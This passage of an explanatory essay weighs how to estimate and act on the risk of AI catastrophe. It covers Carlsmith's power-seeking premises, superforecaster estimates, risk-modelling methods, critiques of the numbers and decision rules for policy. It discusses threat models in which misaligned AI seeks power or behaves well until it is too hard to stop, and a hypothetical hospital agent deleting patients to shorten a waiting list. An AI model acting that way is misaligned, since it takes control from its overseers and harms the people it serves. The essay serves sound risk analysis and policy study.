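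*AI 2027* correctly predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find many users in 2025. It was less accurate about AI persuasion. Second Thoughts quotes a co-author of the forecast as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

Most other social forecasts are too vague or too distant to score. The expert panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Two-thirds of the experts expect AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Even in 2046, people may disagree about whether that has happened and whether AI was the cause.

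### Errors in one direction

The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI on all four tests, and those surveyed by the AI Digest underestimated revenue. Forecasts about coding erred in both directions. Forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores in 2025, but most of the rise they predicted in task length had already happened by May 2026. This is good evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI, but no single correction would fix every forecast.

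Revisions can reveal such a tendency before any outcome is known. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now, so for a rational forecaster:

probability today = average of the probabilities they might hold later

Over time, an unbiased forecaster should revise upward about as much as downward. On the panel's scale of importance, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. One rise in each group proves little, because new evidence moves even unbiased forecasts up or down. If the averages keep rising in later surveys, that will suggest, years before 2040, that the panel is still underestimating AI's effects.

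## How can the risk be assessed when the probabilities are disputed?

A government deciding this year how much freedom AI agents should have can find out where forecasters disagree and whether the disagreement would change its decision, even though it can't wait until 2040 to learn which of them were right.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely misaligned AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By this he meant an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, even if people survive it. His argument concerns systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them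 do. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
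5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to explain why people might use a system that could turn on them. He imagines scientists engineering chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. Even people who distrusted the chimpanzees would feel pressure to use them, because those who refused would lose elections and fall behind their competitors. As the chimpanzees took on more work, they would have more opportunities to take power for themselves.

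Small changes to the probabilities change the result a lot. Lowering every probability by ten percentage points reduces the product to about 1.6%, and raising every one by ten, with the last capped at 100%, increases it to about 12.7%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood, and that readers should hold the numbers "very lightly".

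In May 2022, Joe Carlsmith added a note to his report raising his estimate of the overall risk to above 10%, without saying which premises had changed. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written in 2025, he still described the probability that AI destroys humanity's future as "double-digit".

Someone who thinks the first two premises have already come true can set both probabilities to 100%, which raises the original estimate from 5% to 9.9%. Even that may be too low by Carlsmith's reasoning, because his 40% for the third premise allowed for decades of progress in making AI safe. Systems that arrived in the 2020s would have left researchers much less time.

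### Where the superforecasters disagree

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their combined estimates from May 2023. The "so far" columns below show each premise's probability multiplied by those of all the earlier premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | So far | Superforecasters | So far |
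|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The combined probabilities for the first four premises, which end with a trillion dollars of damage, are fairly close, because the superforecasters' higher figures for the first three make up for much of their lower figure for the fourth. The large disagreement is about whether a disaster of that size would become an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith puts the chance at 38%, while the superforecasters' figures imply 2%. Evidence about whether people can contain a serious failure would therefore settle more of this dispute than evidence about agents'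 goals. Part of the dispute isn't about forecasting, since Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their figures for the separate premises. Combining forecasts one premise at a time can produce such a gap. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two premises a 90% probability and another gives each 10%. The average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives 25%. But if each forecaster's own figures are multiplied first, the results are 81% and 1%, which average 41%.

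Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. He had already taken into account that thoughtful people were less worried than he was, their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how relevant their record on short-term questions was to forecasts spanning decades.

### Does multiplying stages mislead?

Nate Soares, another AI risk researcher, thought 5% far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument, gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%. Carlsmith's own figures for the short version also come to about 5%, so the number of premises doesn't explain the gap. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to find decisive advantages, such as self-replicating nanomachines, mostly by thinking. Carlsmith finds the danger much harder to picture without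 such technologies.

Soares also argued that the method is prone to what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who is 98% sure of each of six steps should be 89% sure of the conclusion, but if caution makes them write 85% for each, the product is only 38%. People may also forget to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If nobody prevented a trillion dollars of damage, for example, they should be less confident that people would prevent the next stage.

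Carlsmith had listed both problems himself, along with a third, that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. He thought this might add a percentage point or two. But he also noted that an argument with few premises can hide how many things must go wrong. He restated his argument in several ways as a check, but the check wasn't very independent because he tried to keep the answers consistent.

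When a risk estimate multiplies probabilities, the choice of events can matter as much as the number of them. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith asks how humanity might fall into a catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state in which one is very unlikely. If safety requires six things to go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all six do is 53%, and the chance of failure is 47%. This version would be too pessimistic if people were reluctant to give high probabilities.

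In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages exaggerate the danger when people are extremely unsure of each step. Suppose the true probability of each of two steps is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a risk of 25%. But three of the four possible combinations give a risk below 1%, and the fourth gives 98%. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe is about 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be under 3%. However, a government that wants to minimise its expected losses would still need to use the average, 25% in this example, because it takes the one bad case in four into account.

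### How engineers' methods have been adapted

For decades, engineers have assessed the risk of disasters by breaking them into steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which used fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back to its causes, while an event tree starts with one event and follows its possible outcomes (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). Carlsmith's premises resemble a single branch of an event tree.

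Suppose a hospital draws a fault tree to estimate the risk that a patient who still needs an operation is dropped from the waiting list. This happens if the agent wrongly marks the patient for removal, which it does once in 1,000 cases, and a clerk fails to notice. If clerks miss one error in ten, the risk is 1 in 10,000. But if clerks read only the agent's summary, which contains the same mistake, they might miss nine in ten. The risk is then nine times higher, although neither the agent nor the clerks have become less reliable in general.

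These methods work best when engineers can list the parts of a system and know how often each one fails. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can divide a neural network into such parts, and that an AI system may discover ways to fail that its designers never listed. The paper compares an AI system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Probabilistic risk assessment is the engineers' general name for estimating how likely and how severe accidents are. The paper's version starts from the AI's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. Assessors trace paths from these to possible harms, then work backwards from the harms to look for paths they missed.

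Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for a broad probability band, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and a written record of the assumptions behind it. Giving a band is more honest than giving a precise figure, but the uncertainty grows quickly when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. If three steps each have a band spanning a factor of ten, the highest possible result is 1,000 times the lowest.

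A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows which events make others more or less likely. Assessors can update the whole network when they learn something. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is trying to shorten the list rather than get patients treated. An agent with that goal would delete a silent patient in 80% of tests, and a well-meaning one would do so by mistake in 5%. After the agent deletes one:

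0.10 × 0.80 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

A single test has raised a probability estimate from 10% to 64%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods because testers keep observing new behaviour that can change estimates in this way. It also warns that experts may overestimate the likelihood of the kind of failure that has recently been in the news.

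*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses such networks to compare the harm from cyberattacks with and without AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, human experts and language models simulating experts estimated how an AI's test scores would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step, and the damage. This harm is easier to estimate than the risk from an AI with its own goals, because there are records of attacks that people carried out without AI.

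Larger networks soon become hard to fill in, because an event that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate probabilities. Ordinary Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as the one between the mutual fund's selling program and the high-frequency traders in the flash crash. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. They also report that experts haven't agreed on which type of model suits which risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless calls for companies to use "state of the art" methods, without defining them.

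### The case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates like Carlsmith's. They don't object to researchers or companies making such estimates. But they think a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification they can examine, and that an expert's hunch does not provide one, even if it is expressed as a percentage.

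Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable reference class for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither helps estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

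A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, but there is no such theory of how AI companies and governments will behave. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids even though nobody has recorded an impact that ended a civilisation. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can calculate how frequency falls as size increases, and can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

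That leaves personal judgement. A forecaster's good record might be a reason to trust it, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record is very weak evidence of how well someone judges rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two answered different sets of questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

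Those figures are so large because the forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the questions obscure the small difference in skill. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough for the Brier score, or about 800 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Forecasters could therefore be tested on rare events in general. But nobody can write 800 questions about events that resemble human extinction by AI, so the argument about scoring depends on which reference class is appropriate.

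Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring rules can also push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that happens. A forecaster who can't decide between 0.1% and 10% does best to report the average, about 5%, which is about half the higher figure but 50 times the lower one.

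Even a good model could be wrong, and that possibility may account for most of the risk. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is 10%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Bostrom has used this point to argue for taking such risks seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude instead that the final figure is bound to be a guess, because no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong.

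### Replies to the critique

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay objects that the uncertainty applies to their claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would make it worse.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities lets others see who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and predictions in words. This is a good argument for forecasts that someone will eventually score, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects. But the argument is weaker for estimates of the probability of extinction.

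Another reader points out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and a single probability of disaster doesn't show this. For an asteroid, a government can compare trying to deflect it with doing nothing. For AI, it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean, because companies already work on making their products do what customers want. The Delphi study of 272 experts did attempt such a comparison, estimating the chance of catastrophe from AI with its own goals at 17% without new precautions and 9% with them.

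Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against using a 5% estimate to justify a law when other careful people say 0.2% or 77%. But people who refuse to choose a number still have to decide whether to act, and either decision implies a judgment about whether the risk is large enough. In a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, a researcher who works on these methods recommends starting with the decision and asking how high the probability would have to be to change it. People who disagree about the exact risk may still agree about whether it is above that threshold.

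### Choosing without agreed odds

Suppose a government must decide whether to permit open-ended goal-setting, which would let companies sell agents that choose and revise their own goals without fixed limits. The losses below are invented and could stand for money, lives or anything else the government cares about.

| | Agents turn out benign | Agents turn out harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | 0 | 100 |
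| Restrict | 10 | 15 |

Restriction costs 10 even if the agents would have been benign, because people lose what the agents could have done for them. It costs 15 if they are harmful, because some companies break the rules. If p is the probability that the agents are harmful, the expected losses are:

permit: 100p

restrict: 10(1 − p) + 15p = 10 + 5p

Permitting is better when 100p is less than 10 + 5p, or when p is below about 10.5%. That threshold lies between the estimates of 1.6% and 12.7% obtained by moving each of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten points. The comparison shows how a modest disagreement about each premise could reverse a decision, although Carlsmith's estimate isn't for exactly this outcome.

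Minimax regret is a way to choose without agreeing on p. An option's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best option in the same circumstances. If the agents are harmful, a government that permitted them loses 100 when it could have lost 15, so its regret is 85. If they are benign, a government that restricted them has a regret of 10. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is restriction.

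With two options and two possible outcomes, this rule always gives the same answer as assuming that each outcome has a 50% chance, so it doesn't fully avoid the dispute over probabilities. Hardly anyone who thinks harm has a 1% chance would accept a rule that treats the chance as 50%.

The answer also depends on the losses. Suppose benign agents would speed up medical research so much that restriction leads to a loss of 90 if they are benign and 95 if they are harmful. Minimax regret then favours permission (5 against 90), and so does expected loss unless harm is at least 95% likely. If the loss from harm in the original table were 1,000,000 instead of 100, perhaps because harm would prevent many future generations from existing, restriction would have the lower expected loss whenever the chance of harm was above 1 in 100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which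 even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. People who can't agree on the probabilities may find it just as hard to agree on the losses.

It may be easier to agree on a policy that does reasonably well whoever is right. Suppose the government could permit the agents but also prepare for failure, with backups, emergency plans and staff who can take over. Preparation costs 4 if the agents are benign and limits the total loss to 24 if they are harmful. These are the expected losses at four of the probabilities above:

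| | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 1.6 | 5.1 | 12.7 | 77.0 |
| Restrict | 10.1 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Permit and prepare | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 19.4 |

Preparation is the best option in the two middle columns and is never more than about 6 worse than the best option. Analysts call such a choice robust. But it is robust only because of the assumption that preparation prevents most of the harm. If preparation reduced the loss only from 100 to 80, it would not be the best option at any probability.

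### Proposals to limit what agents may do

Some researchers would restrict agents without settling on a probability of catastrophe. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows as they give agents more control. They rank agents by how much the model decides, up to full autonomy, where it can write and run new code by itself. They favour agents that leave people some control.

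The argument in "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" needs only the claim that more autonomy brings more risk, which is much easier to defend than a probability of extinction. But benefits can also grow with autonomy, so the claim doesn't settle where to stop. The paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code, which many ordinary coding agents now do. This definition concerns an agent's means more than its goals. A hospital agent with an exact, fixed target could count as fully autonomous because it writes code, while one with a vague target and a short list of tools might not.

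The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would build AI without goals. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he considers goal-driven systems the most likely to cause a catastrophe, including those that only form sub-goals to achieve what people asked for. He writes that the safest AI he can imagine has no agency. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but would not act. It could advise researchers or check actions that AI agents propose. If it estimated that an action was too likely to cause harm, the surrounding software would block it.

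This approach still relies on probabilities, but they concern single actions, so testers can compare many of them with actual outcomes. The limit on risk per action would have to be strict, since even a tiny risk adds up over millions of actions. Someone could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by connecting its answers to tools. Bengio mentions Auto-GPT, a program that did this with earlier language models.

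In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slower AI development, though he opposes a general pause. His proposals for leading companies include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

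Waiting can be very valuable if it reveals which outcome to expect. Suppose a temporary restriction adds a loss of 1 to the original table, and a test during that time shows for certain whether the agents are harmful. The government then permits them if they are benign, for a total loss of 1, or keeps the restriction if they are harmful, for a total loss of 16. This gives a lower expected loss than permitting them immediately whenever the chance of harm is above about 1.2%. But the calculation assumes a perfect test. A test like the one the CoinRun agent passed, with the coin always in the usual place, would reveal nothing no matter how long the government waited.

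Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, goes further than Amodei. He writes that no company, including his own, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He supports the right kind of global ban on developing it until people understand much better how to do so safely, though he warns that a ban would carry risks too.

### Unpredictability and the law

Under existing law, a company's liability can depend on what it could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues explain that people who use a machine or appoint a human agent aren't automatically responsible for everything that goes wrong. A court may ask whether the risk was foreseeable and whether they took suitable precautions. If a hospital's AI agent harmed a patient, the hospital could therefore argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, and the patient might have no one to hold responsible. Reed and colleagues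 suggest sharing responsibility among the developer, the company that adapted the agent and the hospital, according to what each knew and could control.

Rules that companies must meet before selling a product have a similar weakness. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release. The paper describes an agent that Anthropic put in charge of an office vending machine, which lost money by selling metal cubes below cost. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. At *The Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The second trial alone would have given an inspector a poor idea of what to expect from the third.

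### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer measures that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. They develop this approach, which they call resilience, in *AI as Normal Technology*. Better protection for hospital computers, for example, is useful against human criminals as well as AI agents. The reader who wrote that uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower accepts this, but adds that the measures should also be adequate if the risk is high.

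Resilience affects the step where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most, which is whether a very damaging failure would lead to people permanently losing power. Carlsmith accepts that people often respond to disasters by changing course. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and AI failures could similarly lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. He thinks such corrections could prevent a catastrophe. They could also fail if AI improved too fast for people to learn from each accident, or if misaligned systems behaved well until they were too difficult to stop. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast as before makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that AI will improve too fast.

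Resilience helps most with failures that people notice in time to repair. A hospital that keeps a separate copy of its waiting list can restore a patient's deleted entry whether the cause was a misaligned agent, a hacker or a clerk's mistake, and it doesn't need to know which is most likely. The copy is much less useful if the agent can also change the copy, or if nobody notices the deletion until the patient is too ill for surgery.
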